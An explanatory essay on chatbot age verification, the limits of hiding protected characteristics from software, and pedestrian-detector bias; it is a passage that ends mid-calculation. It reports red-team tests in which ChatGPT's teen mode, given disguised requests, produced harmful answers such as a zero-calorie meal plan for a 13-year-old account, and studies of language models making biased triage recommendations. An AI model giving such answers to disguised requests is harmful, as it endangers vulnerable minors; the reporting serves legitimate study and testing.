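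The company can catch more minors by flagging accounts on weaker evidence. Suppose this raises the share of minors it catches to 95% and the share of adults it wrongly flags to 15%. It then catches another 5,000 minors and wrongly flags another 90,000 adults, or 18 adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worth it depends on what a missed minor would see and what the adults have to hand over.

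Even so, prediction spares most adults from having to prove their age. A rule that made everyone do so would require documents or selfies from all 900,000 adults, twenty times as many as in the first version of the example. But prediction requires the company to analyse the behaviour of all one million users.

### Estimating age from a face

Persona may ask a flagged user for a live selfie. Software can estimate age from a face without identifying the user, and the company can then delete the picture.

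The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that estimates age from photographs of faces, using millions of government photographs. Its main report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), includes results up to August 2025. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, the best program was wrong by 2.2 years on average and the worst by 5.9. Poor pictures make the errors larger. One program from the British company Yoti was wrong by 3.3 years on the office photographs and 4.3 on webcam pictures from border crossings, which are probably closer than the office photographs to a selfie taken in a dark bedroom.

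Because of these errors, a service cannot simply admit everyone whose estimated age is 18. It can set a higher bar, such as 25, and ask anyone who appears younger for other proof. NIST calls this a "Challenge-25" policy, and some shops do the same for alcohol. Suppose all 135,000 flagged users in the example send a selfie. With the rates that NIST measured for software from the company Regula, one of the most accurate, the outcome would be:

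| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who pass as adults | Adults who need other proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1,890 (2.1%) | 3,105 (6.9%) |
| 25 | 270 (0.3%) | 5,670 (12.6%) |
| 28 | 90 (0.1%) | 8,550 (19.0%) |
| 31 | 90 (0.1%) | 11,475 (25.5%) |

The figures for adults are too optimistic, because NIST averaged evenly over ages 18 to 71, while the adults whom a classifier mistakes for teenagers are probably mostly young. With a threshold of 25, the Regula software would reject 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds. If all 45,000 wrongly flagged adults were between 18 and 20, about 41,000 would still need to show a document after the face check.

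Results for minors also varied widely by program and sex. With a bar of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 1.9% with the best program to 52% with the worst. Girls usually passed more often than boys. With Yoti's most recent program in the report, 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 passed, compared with 0.8% of boys. NIST says that errors were almost always higher for female faces in its first round of tests, for unknown reasons.

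Hanaoka and colleagues had no record of ethnicity, so they used region of birth as a proxy. Among 17-year-old girls, a program from Innovatrics passed 17% of those born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe, but one from Dermalog passed 11% of the East African girls and about 30% of the other two groups. Some of these groups are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gaps are too wide to be due to chance. A company that picked the program with the best average could still leave one group of girls much less protected than the others.

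According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and the gaps between demographic groups were both falling among the newest age estimation programs by May 2026, and a later Dermalog version had the lowest false positive rate at the age-25 threshold.

NIST tested still photographs, and did not test cosmetics, disguises or repeated attempts. Retrying could matter because estimates vary from one picture to the next. When tested on photographs that the artist Noah Kalina has taken of himself almost daily since 2000, even the most consistent programs gave ages that varied by about two years around their own trend. In a video of one NIST researcher, thick-rimmed glasses tended to raise the estimate. A 17-year-old with a 2.4% chance of passing each attempt would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten independent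 attempts. Real attempts by the same person are not independent, since some people look older than they are, but a limit on retries would still help.

An earlier photograph of the same person at a known age can reduce the software's errors. In NIST's tests, adding one cut the average error of an Idemia program from 3.02 years to 1.99. But the service would then have to identify its users, by keeping a dated picture of each one's face and matching new selfies to it.

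### Checking a document

A government document is better evidence of a user's age than any estimate. Persona asks for a photograph of a passport, driving licence or similar card that shows the holder's full name, date of birth and face. It checks the date of birth and compares the face with a live selfie, so that a child can't use an older sibling's licence. Persona then sends OpenAI the date of birth, but not the document. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes documents and selfies within seven days.

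Requiring an identity document shuts out adults who don't have a suitable one. It also puts a name, a face and a date of birth in one place, which makes a target for thieves. Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, let users who disputed its judgement of their age send in a photograph of an identity document. An outside customer-support company reviewed these appeals. In September 2025 Discord discovered that an intruder had got into its support system, and the intruder demanded a ransom.

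Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that about 70,000 users may have had photographs of their identity documents exposed. The hackers may also have obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of payment card numbers and messages to support staff. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million document photographs. According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), Discord blamed its support company, 5CA. The company denied that its systems had been hacked and suggested human error.

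The victims had sent their documents to correct a judgement about their age. They were in the same position as the 45,000 adults in the example, so each time a classifier mistakes an adult for a child, another document can end up in such a store.

Quick deletion makes a theft much less damaging. If those 45,000 adults verified at an even rate over a year and the checker deleted each file after seven days, a thief would find about 860 documents at any one time, compared with all 45,000 at the end of the year without deletion. But a deletion rule at Persona would not cover a copy that a user attached to a customer support complaint, and Discord's leak came from a support system.

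### Does knowing the age protect children?

A chatbot that knows a user's age protects a child only if it then behaves differently. Two tests of ChatGPT in late 2026 cast doubt on whether it does. In one, testers from Common Sense Media, an American child-advocacy group, posed as 13-year-olds on accounts linked to a parent. They talked for up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, and the parent received no alert (Fowler, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026). Some other protections they tested did work.

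The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts as teenagers and asked for harmful material. When the researchers disguised their requests, 82% of the answers were harmful, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). ChatGPT gave the meal plan in the title to an account with a stated age of 13.

These results help to show where more effort would pay off. Suppose a determined teenager disguises a request, and an account for adults would always answer it. The chance that the teenager gets no harmful answer is

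chance that the classifier catches the teenager × chance that the teen version withholds the harmful answer

With the example's classifier and the campaign group's figure, this is 0.90 × 0.18 ≈ 0.16. A classifier that caught 99% of minors would raise it only to 0.18, and would probably send many more adults to Persona. If the teen version withheld 80% of harmful answers, the result would be 0.72 even with the original classifier. The calculation applies to teenagers who try to get around the rules, and the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble. Younger or less persistent children may benefit more.

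Both groups used testers' accounts, so they measured what ChatGPT does, not what happens to teenagers. There is still no evidence that age prediction has reduced harm to real children, while the Discord leak shows that checking documents puts users' privacy at risk.

### Proving "over 18" and nothing else

Bar staff who check a driving licence see the customer's name and address, although they only need to know whether the customer is old enough. Cryptography lets people prove their age without showing the rest. An issuer, such as a public agency, first checks who the person is, then places a digitally signed statement, "over 18", in an app on their phone. A website that receives the statement can verify the signature without learning the person's name.

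The signature itself can still identify the person. It is a long number that differs for every statement, so if two websites receive the same one, their operators can tell that they have the same visitor. If the issuer has kept a copy, it can tell them the visitor's name. Pseudonyms on pedestrians' phones create the same linking problem. An app can hold a batch of statements and use each one once, which stops websites from matching visitors by signature, but the issuer could still match the statements to a name.

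A zero-knowledge proof solves that problem. The app uses a calculation to prove to the website that it holds a valid signature from an approved issuer, without sending the signature. Each proof looks different, so the websites and the issuer have no common number to match, even if they cooperate.

The European Union's age-verification app is meant to work this way. In its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, the European Commission promises that a website will learn only whether the user meets the age threshold, and that nobody can use the app to connect visits to different websites. The Commission says the zero-knowledge proof has been the mandatory method since a revision in August 2026, but the specification keeps a plain signed statement as a fallback. The guarantee is weaker whenever a website or phone uses the fallback.

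The app also keeps the identity check, since the European Commission's *How It Works* requires the issuer to verify each user's identity reliably before giving out a proof. In *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea* (2026), written before the August revision, Babenhauserheide objects that many people would have to identify themselves by video to one of a few providers, which would become obvious targets for thieves. At that time, the specification also required users to renew their proofs every three months.

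Even with the proof, a website sees the visitor's internet address and browser details, which may be enough to recognise them. A chatbot company also has the user's account and everything they have written. The app would mainly save users from sending a document to a company like Persona, and keep OpenAI from receiving an adult's date of birth when a "yes" would be enough.

The app can prove that a user has reached different ages, and checking several of them can reveal more than checking one. Proof that someone is at least 13 but under 15 shows that they are 13 or 14. A chatbot with a single teen version doesn't need that much detail.

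Anonymity also makes cheating harder to catch. If a proof reveals nothing about its owner, a website cannot easily tell that one adult's phone is producing proofs for a school class. Designers can tie proofs to a particular phone and limit how often the phone uses each one, but they can't stop a father from unlocking his phone and handing it to his daughter.

### Who should have to prove their age?

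Laws already push companies to check users' ages. About half of US states have some law on online age verification, and Australia has a very broad restriction, according to Barnett (2026), *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Most of these laws concern pornography or social media. Britain has required effective age checks on pornography sites since July 2025.

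Some laws instead depend on what the company knows. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires special protections for users the operator knows are minors. COPPA, the American children's privacy law of 1998, covers general-audience services only when the operator knows that a user is under 13. A company can avoid these duties by not asking users their age, which is one reason legislators have moved towards requiring age checks.

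The European Commission has asked all EU member states to introduce the age-verification app by the end of 2026, as Ververis explains in *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade* (2026). In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a proposal for an EU Kids Act, which is not yet law. It would ban children under 13 from social media and those under 15 from having personal accounts.

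Child-safety advocates can argue that a service which relies on stated birth dates has chosen not to know its users' ages. A company that cannot tell ages has to treat children as adults or adults as children, and it will usually treat children as adults because adults pay. An adult who goes through a check loses a few minutes and runs a small risk if the data is deleted promptly, while a child who is encouraged to starve may die. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. That would make accurate checks more important, since the 10,000 minors whom the classifier in the example misses would still have the adult version.

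Privacy advocates reply that a service can't identify children without also checking adults, and in *The EU Kids Act is going to force identity verification* (2026), Walsh argues that any robust age check amounts to identity verification for everyone. If that data is stolen, people can't change their face or date of birth as they could a password. The checks would also harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking how to leave a violent husband, or a gay seventeen-year-old whose parents would throw him out. They may not ask if they fear that a company will connect the question to their name. Barnett adds that age-verification laws tend to fail, so people may lose privacy for little protection.

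The privacy argument is strongest against compulsory age checks for every user, and weaker against a system like OpenAI's, where an adult who declines to prove their age can keep asking most questions. The child-safety argument for checks is strongest for sexual role play, which adults can do without until they have proved their age. Companies can improve answers about self-harm without settling the argument about checks. A chatbot that gave no one instructions for starving themselves would protect adults as well as the 10,000 minors whom the classifier missed.

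## Does hiding a characteristic stop a system from acting on it?

An age check collects a fact about people so that a chatbot can act on it. With race or sex, the usual worry is that a system will act on the fact. Deleting it from the input is easy, and an inspector can confirm the deletion by reading the list of inputs. Deletion also protects privacy, because a system cannot leak data it doesn't have. But software can still treat two groups differently by relying on proxies for the characteristic, and it sometimes makes worse decisions without the characteristic itself.

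### Two invented cases

Suppose a city has 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in district 1. A lender has no record of anyone's group. Its software approves applicants from district 1 and rejects the rest, because borrowers from district 1 have repaid slightly more often. If everyone applies, the software approves 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, so a member of group A is four times as likely to get a loan.

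Deleting the address would help only if nothing else in the file indicated the applicant's group. Suppose the file also shows which school each applicant attended and where they buy groceries, and that each of these facts also divides the groups 80 to 20. If one clue points to group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 4 to 1. If three such clues point to group A and are independent, the odds are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%. Real clues overlap, which lowers the figure, but a real file may contain hundreds of them.

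In the lending case, deleting the characteristic leaves an existing disparity in place. Deletion can also create a new error. Suppose a blood-test result means a 20% risk of serious illness in group A and a 40% risk in group B, and 1,000 patients from each group have this result. Of these, 200 from group A and 400 from group B will become seriously ill. A risk estimate that doesn't use group membership will be 600 out of 2,000, or 30%, for everyone, which is too high for group A and too low for group B.

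If the hospital has 1,000 monitored beds, the blind rule can only assign them at random among these patients, and about 300 of those who will become ill get one. A rule that uses group membership gives every bed to group B, and 400 of those who will become ill get one. Many people would still object to that rule, because the 200 people in group A who will become ill get no bed. A hospital that hides the group never has to choose between the two rules, but about 100 more people become ill without a bed.

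The error for a group also grows as its share of the patients shrinks. If 1,800 of the patients came from group A and 200 from group B, the blind rule would estimate everyone's risk at 22%, which is nearly right for group A but little more than half the true risk for group B. Real scores can fail in the same way. The organ-failure score overestimated deaths among Black patients even though it didn't use race as an input.

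### Knowing which cases are alike

The formal reply to deletion comes from computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, reject what they call "fairness through blindness" and start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. Similar here means similar for the task at hand, such as repaying a loan or needing a bed. They express this as a distance between any two people, which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are entirely different. The system gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it has to obey one condition:

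difference between the probabilities for x and y ≤ distance between x and y

If two patients are 0.05 apart and one has a 60% chance of getting a bed, the other must have a chance between 55% and 65%. Within that limit, the system's owner can pursue any goal.

Suppose that in the blood-test case the distance between two patients is the difference in their true risk. Two patients with the same result, one from each group, are then 0.2 apart, so the hospital may treat them somewhat differently. A group B patient with a better result and a true risk of 20% is at distance 0 from the group A patient, so the two must have the same chance of a bed. To calculate either distance, the hospital needs to know the patients' groups as well as their test results.

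Dwork and colleagues give the example of a group whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An employer who ignores group membership and recruits economics students will hire the wrong people from the first group. Hiring from both groups in proportion to their size would not fix this.

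The condition is only as good as the distance it uses, and critics can fairly complain that it just shifts the hard question to how that distance is chosen. Two people with different credit scores may be equally reliable borrowers if one of them has never had a chance to build up a score. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. They want it to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil-rights organisation propose it.

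Their scheme is less intrusive than its name suggests because it separates the data owner, a trusted party that holds people's records and classifies them, from the vendor that wants to use the result. In a hospital, a records office could use group membership to calculate each patient's risk and send the triage team only the number. The team would know no more about patients' group membership than it would under masking, but the risk number would be right.

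### A program that never used race

Deleting a characteristic also fails if the software predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, a type of software that affected millions of people. The software did not use race, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for need. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

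Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year to treat, while the other can't get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. Software that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second person well below the first. Removing race, name and address from the file makes no difference, because the mistake is in predicting cost instead of how sick people are.

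Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness, than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A health system can largely remove it by predicting illness instead of cost, without using race in the decision, but the researchers needed to know patients' race to find the disparity.

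### Race in an X-ray

An engineer can look for proxies in a spreadsheet and remove them, but this may be impossible with images. Radiologists have generally assumed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained software to predict the race that patients had reported, and also tested it on images from other hospitals. They measured success by the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen patient of a given race as more likely to be of that race than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The software scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

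They then looked for a proxy for race that could explain the predictions. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Removing bone density information left the score for Black patients at about 0.95. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Blurring the images did lower the score, to between 0.64 and 0.72, but images that blurred would be of little use to a doctor. An engineer who wanted to hide race in these images would therefore not know what to remove.

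Other images may reveal less. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, software predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but its predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well between institutions. The researchers concluded that the software was picking up other differences between the groups. A difference that reveals race is still a proxy for it, so this finding does little to help anyone who hopes to hide race.

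Software that can predict race does not necessarily use it in other decisions. Gichoya and colleagues trained their software to predict race, whereas a hospital trains it to detect pneumonia. They cite earlier work in which diagnostic software, given only chest X-rays, was more likely to classify sick Black and female patients as healthy than sick white and male ones. This is what we would expect if the software used race and sex, but biased diagnoses in its training data could also explain it.

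### Identical patients with different labels

Deleting a characteristic looks much better when the label itself causes the problem. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in how they described the patient's background. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, more often suggesting CT or MRI scans for patients with a high income and no further tests for those with a low income.

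The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health evaluation more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models made mental health recommendations six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups. A psychiatric assessment does not help someone with a sore wrist, and the label may draw attention away from the physical problem.

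GPT-5 did no better when *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 500 cases, the same number of labels and a version with no label. The model recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ labels, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with the older GPT-4o.

These tests show that labels change the advice. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) also tested what happens without the labels. Young and Matthews added invented first names to emergency records from a Boston hospital and made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and a first name to match. Five language models rated each record's urgency on the five-level scale that American emergency departments use, then rated the same records without name, age or sex. Young and Matthews measured the ratings' agreement with the hospital's own on a scale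 where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Pairs with different ratings, full record | Pairs with different ratings, blinded record | Agreement with hospital, full → blinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 0.54 → 0.45 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.50 → 0.46 |
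| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.44 → 0.21 |

For Gemini, blinding worked almost perfectly and reduced accuracy only slightly. Once name, age and sex are removed, the two records in a pair are identical, so any remaining difference in the other rows is random variation in the model's output. Nemotron gave different ratings to identical text in most cases, which makes it unfit for triage regardless of whether sex affects its ratings.

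On the full records, DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. After blinding, the ratio was 1 to 1. Deletion therefore removed DeepSeek's bias against women but did not reduce the randomness in its ratings.

One obvious cause of the accuracy lost in every row is that the blinded records left out age along with name and sex. Age matters to a triage nurse because chest pain is more alarming at 70 than at 20.

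A hospital could instead keep the facts in the record and instruct the model to ignore them, which Young and Matthews also tested. The instruction left the share of differing ratings at 11.7% for Gemini, and raised it from 12.7% to 34.3% for Mistral and from 9.9% to 38.1% for GPT-4.1-Nano. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, found a similar weakness in ten open models that rated children's cases. Their prompt listed the facts that must not affect the rating, including race, insurance and housing. They then added one fact at a time to the record, such as the family's need for an interpreter. The rating changed in 16.02% of cases with Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, and in 5.27% after they trained it further on triage cases. Larger models and medical models did not consistently change their ratings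 less often.

Staff need to know that a family needs an interpreter, so the hospital can't simply delete that fact, but it can leave it out of the text that the model rates and show it to the nurse on another screen. This is probably the best use of deletion in this setting, because the model loses no information that bears on urgency.

None of this work covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may react less to labels. Swapping labels also doesn't test how models respond to differences in how patients word their complaints, or to clues in the rest of the record. Both records in a pair list the same medicines, but in real records a prescription for contraceptives or a prostate drug reveals the patient's sex without any label. Gemini's 0.5% therefore shows that the model stopped reacting to the label, but not that it would treat real women and men alike. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based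 Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 proxies of this broad type, each in a positive and a negative wording. Certain words changed the models' severity ratings whether the wording was positive or negative.

### Taking race out of the kidney formula

In one rare case, a whole country removed race from a formula for kidney function, and researchers could follow the patients. Doctors usually measure creatinine, a waste product also used in the organ-failure score, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Studies had found higher average creatinine in people who identified as Black, so the formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function for the same blood test result (HCPLive, 2026).

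In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex, one white and one Black, have blood tests that give an estimate of 18 before the formula adds 16% for Black patients. The white patient's waiting time can begin at once, but the Black patient's estimate rises to 20.9, so that patient has to wait until their kidneys deteriorate further.

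The network that runs American transplants, the OPTN, banned race-inclusive formulas for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in June 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost. A second policy, in force since 5 January 2023, gives that time back (OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations*). Removing race from the formula required no data on patients' race, but restoring lost time did, so transplant programmes received a list of their candidates recorded as Black (HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*).

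Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after the second policy among 181,314 candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years, according to HealthDay. This is a large correction compared with the usual three-to-five-year wait for a kidney. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings right after the change and then levelled off (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

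Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026), a law firm's summary of the study, adds that other groups' access did not fall. Some patients may still have lost out, because when 21,119 people move forward on a waiting list, others move back relative to them. The total number of transplants rose in the same period, which may have made up for this.

In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 274 Black patients at one transplant centre were eligible for extra waiting time. Of these, 109 received it and 104 could not, because the centre did not have the old laboratory results that would have shown when they should have qualified. Nine had died. Privacy law generally favours deleting records that an organisation no longer needs, but here a blood test from years earlier could improve a patient's place in the queue.

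The new formula is also a blind rule. If average creatinine does differ between the groups, one formula for everybody will underestimate kidney function in many Black patients and overestimate it in many others, as in the invented blood-test case. A low estimate gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a cancer drug or to turn someone down as a donor for a relative. Patients whose estimate is too high may learn late that their kidneys are failing. Doctors can reduce both errors by measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does. This test costs more than asking someone's race, but it measures something about the patient's own body, so doctors don't have to rely on a crude guess about a group.

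### Guessing from ordinary text

A triage program can leave out the field for sex, but a chatbot has to read what its user writes. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes how language models infer location, age, income and sex from people's texts. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) adds occupation and ethnicity, which models can infer from ordinary conversation that contains no direct identifier.

Suppose someone writes, "Since I retired from the primary school, I get a tight feeling in my chest when I walk up from the tram stop, and my husband wants me to see someone." The message gives no name or age, but the writer is probably a woman of about 60 or more who lives in a city with trams and had a teacher's income or less. Researchers tell models to look for clues like these. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a test in which a model infers one attribute from a few texts. For age, the instructions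 suggest career dates, retirement and the ages of the writer's children as clues. They tell the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an answer.

*Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple models can infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments, and argues that large language models may be better at it, even if nobody designed them for it. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a Gemini model guessed people's attributes from the advertisements they had seen online rather than from their own words. It picked the right age bracket 41.18% of the time, against 20.84% for a method that always named the most common bracket. On average, its age guesses were off by less than one bracket. Income was harder to infer.

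Even if a model guesses the wrong age bracket in most cases, its errors don't protect people much. A woman it wrongly classifies as 75 gets the treatment meant for a 75-year-old. And over thousands of users, rough guesses are enough to treat older people differently on average.

People can try to remove personal details from their messages before sending them. *Beyond PII* notes that users who do this by hand fall short because it is tedious, and that researchers have built browser extensions that highlight what a message reveals. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) takes a more selective approach, as its title suggests, and tests how well a model can infer someone's attributes before and after anonymisation. In the message about chest pain, the tram stop and the school can go because they are irrelevant to the writer's heart. Her retirement is harder to remove because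 it is the only hint of her age, and a model that doesn't know her age may underestimate the danger.

A filter of this type has to find the clues before it can remove them, so it must make the same inferences it is meant to prevent. If it runs on the user's phone, that does little harm. If the chatbot company runs it on a server, the company has already received the original message, so the filter protects the user only from the model that writes the answer.

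### How much hiding achieves

The invented lending case suggests a rough way to estimate what deletion is worth. Suppose software would treat two groups differently by some gap if it saw the label. Without the label, it guesses each person's group from the rest of the record, is right with probability p for both groups, and acts on the guess as it would have acted on the label. The gap that remains is

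remaining gap = original gap × (2p − 1)

A lender that openly reserved its loans for group A would approve 100% of that group and none of the other, a gap of 100 points. If its software instead guesses each applicant's group from their district and is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), the gap shrinks to 60 points, as in the example. If p is 0.5, the guesses are no better than chance and the gap disappears. If p is 0.95, deleting the record of group membership removes only a tenth of the gap.

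For most characteristics, deletion is easy and effective in a short triage record with a few vital signs and a complaint, because the rest of the record reveals little about them. An X-ray or a chatbot's memory of two years of conversation reveals much more, so deletion is less effective there. In the same hospital, removing the "race" field might stop a program that rates short notes from acting on race, but do almost nothing for one that examines scans.

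The formula favors deletion too much when the decision needs the information a characteristic carries. A patient's sexual orientation, income and name are irrelevant to a broken wrist, so a hospital loses nothing by keeping them from the software. Age does affect how dangerous chest pain is, and hiding it makes the rating worse for the old people the deletion might be meant to protect. Race is a harder case because it may be irrelevant to the body and still matter to the accuracy of a score. Whether it does depends on whether the score is calibrated for each group, which a hospital can't check if its records leave out race.

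## Can unequal errors be found without recording who people are?

A carmaker that wants to test its cars for fairness has the same problem as that hospital. The software that detects pedestrians draws a box around each person it finds, but doesn't record their age, skin colour or any disability. If the software misses children more often than adults, the difference won't appear in the car's logs. A rule about how to treat children in a crash is useless if the software doesn't detect the child.

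### Whom the detectors miss

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight publicly available pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images taken from vehicles in Europe and the United States. Two annotators labelled people as child or adult and as male or female, and a third person helped settle disagreements. There were 20,115 age labels and 16,070 sex labels, and 3,513 people in the American images also had a label for lighter or darker skin. Li and colleagues left out anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, which left the easier cases. The miss rates below are averages over the eight detectors.

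| Group | Missed, all images | Missed, night images |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Adults | 23.8% | 37.7% |
| Female | 21.5% | 36.6% |
| Male | 20.3% | 33.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 44.0% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 47.2% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults, and the more accurate detectors were no fairer. Cascade RCNN missed the fewest adults, 5.1%, but missed 26.6% of children. The average gaps for sex and skin tone were small, but at night six detectors missed women and girls significantly more often than men and boys. Across all images, three detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often than people with darker skin.

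Size probably explains much of the age gap, because children fill fewer pixels and small objects are harder to detect. Only 591 of the labelled people were children, but the gap barely changed when Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already concluded that the leading detectors of the time did clearly worse on children.

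These are research programs, and the cars on the road use different systems. A commercial robotaxi usually has radar and laser scanners as well as cameras, and it records each pedestrian in many images. Suppose its software misses a child in 27% of images. If the misses were independent, it would miss the child in five images in a row only about 0.1% of the time. But a child who is small and in shadow in one image is probably still small and in shadow in the next, so the real figure would be higher.

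Li and colleagues point out that one of the detectors they tested, YOLOX, extends a series also used in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Later research suggests that newer detectors are still uneven. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They worked out each person's posture automatically from marked joints, and found that detectors were more likely to miss people standing with their legs together or seen from the side, as people crossing in front of a car usually are. Hidden legs also reduced detection more than a hidden head or upper body, which matters on streets where parked cars hide pedestrians' legs.

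Neither study tested a carmaker's own system. Cruise disputed the reports that its robotaxis struggled to detect children, and Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash doesn't include how often its software misses them. The objection is right that the 20-point gap may not hold for robotaxis. But that is no reason to think they have no gap, and the companies have the footage to find out.

Unequal treatment can also begin after detection. Human drivers yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on race and sex, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models that make driving decisions can do the same. A test that only counts missed pedestrians would not find this bias.

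### People missing from the data

Li and colleagues found the gap for children because someone had looked at thousands of strangers and recorded which ones were children. They have no figure for wheelchair users because they considered disability too hard to label consistently from a vehicle's camera. According to *PMMA* (2026), which presents new images of people with mobility aids, widely used driving datasets do not separate pedestrians with such aids from those without.

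Some specialised datasets include people who use mobility aids. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes one with more than 17,000 images of people on foot, in wheelchairs, on crutches and with walking frames. The dataset uses depth data partly to protect privacy, but all its images come from indoor places such as hospitals. Datasets for predicting how people move also have gaps. *Text to Blind Motion* (2024) reports that no earlier 3D dataset of human movement included people with disabilities, although blind pedestrians can move very differently depending on whether they use a cane or a guide dog.

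The reason is often practical. *WheelPose* (2024) points to data collection that disabled people cannot easily take part in, such as motion-capture rigs that a wheelchair user may be unable to get through. Adding more pictures is not always enough. *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets* (2022) recounts a simulation by the researcher Treviranus in which driving software would have run over someone who propelled their wheelchair backwards. After training on more examples of wheelchair users, the software made the same mistake with greater confidence, perhaps because most people in those examples were moving forwards.

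### How many people a test needs

Finding a gap requires facts about some people, and statistics can tell us how many. Suppose a detector finds 90% of adults, and the carmaker wants to know whether it finds only 85% of children. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real one. With 0.90 and 0.85,

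n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

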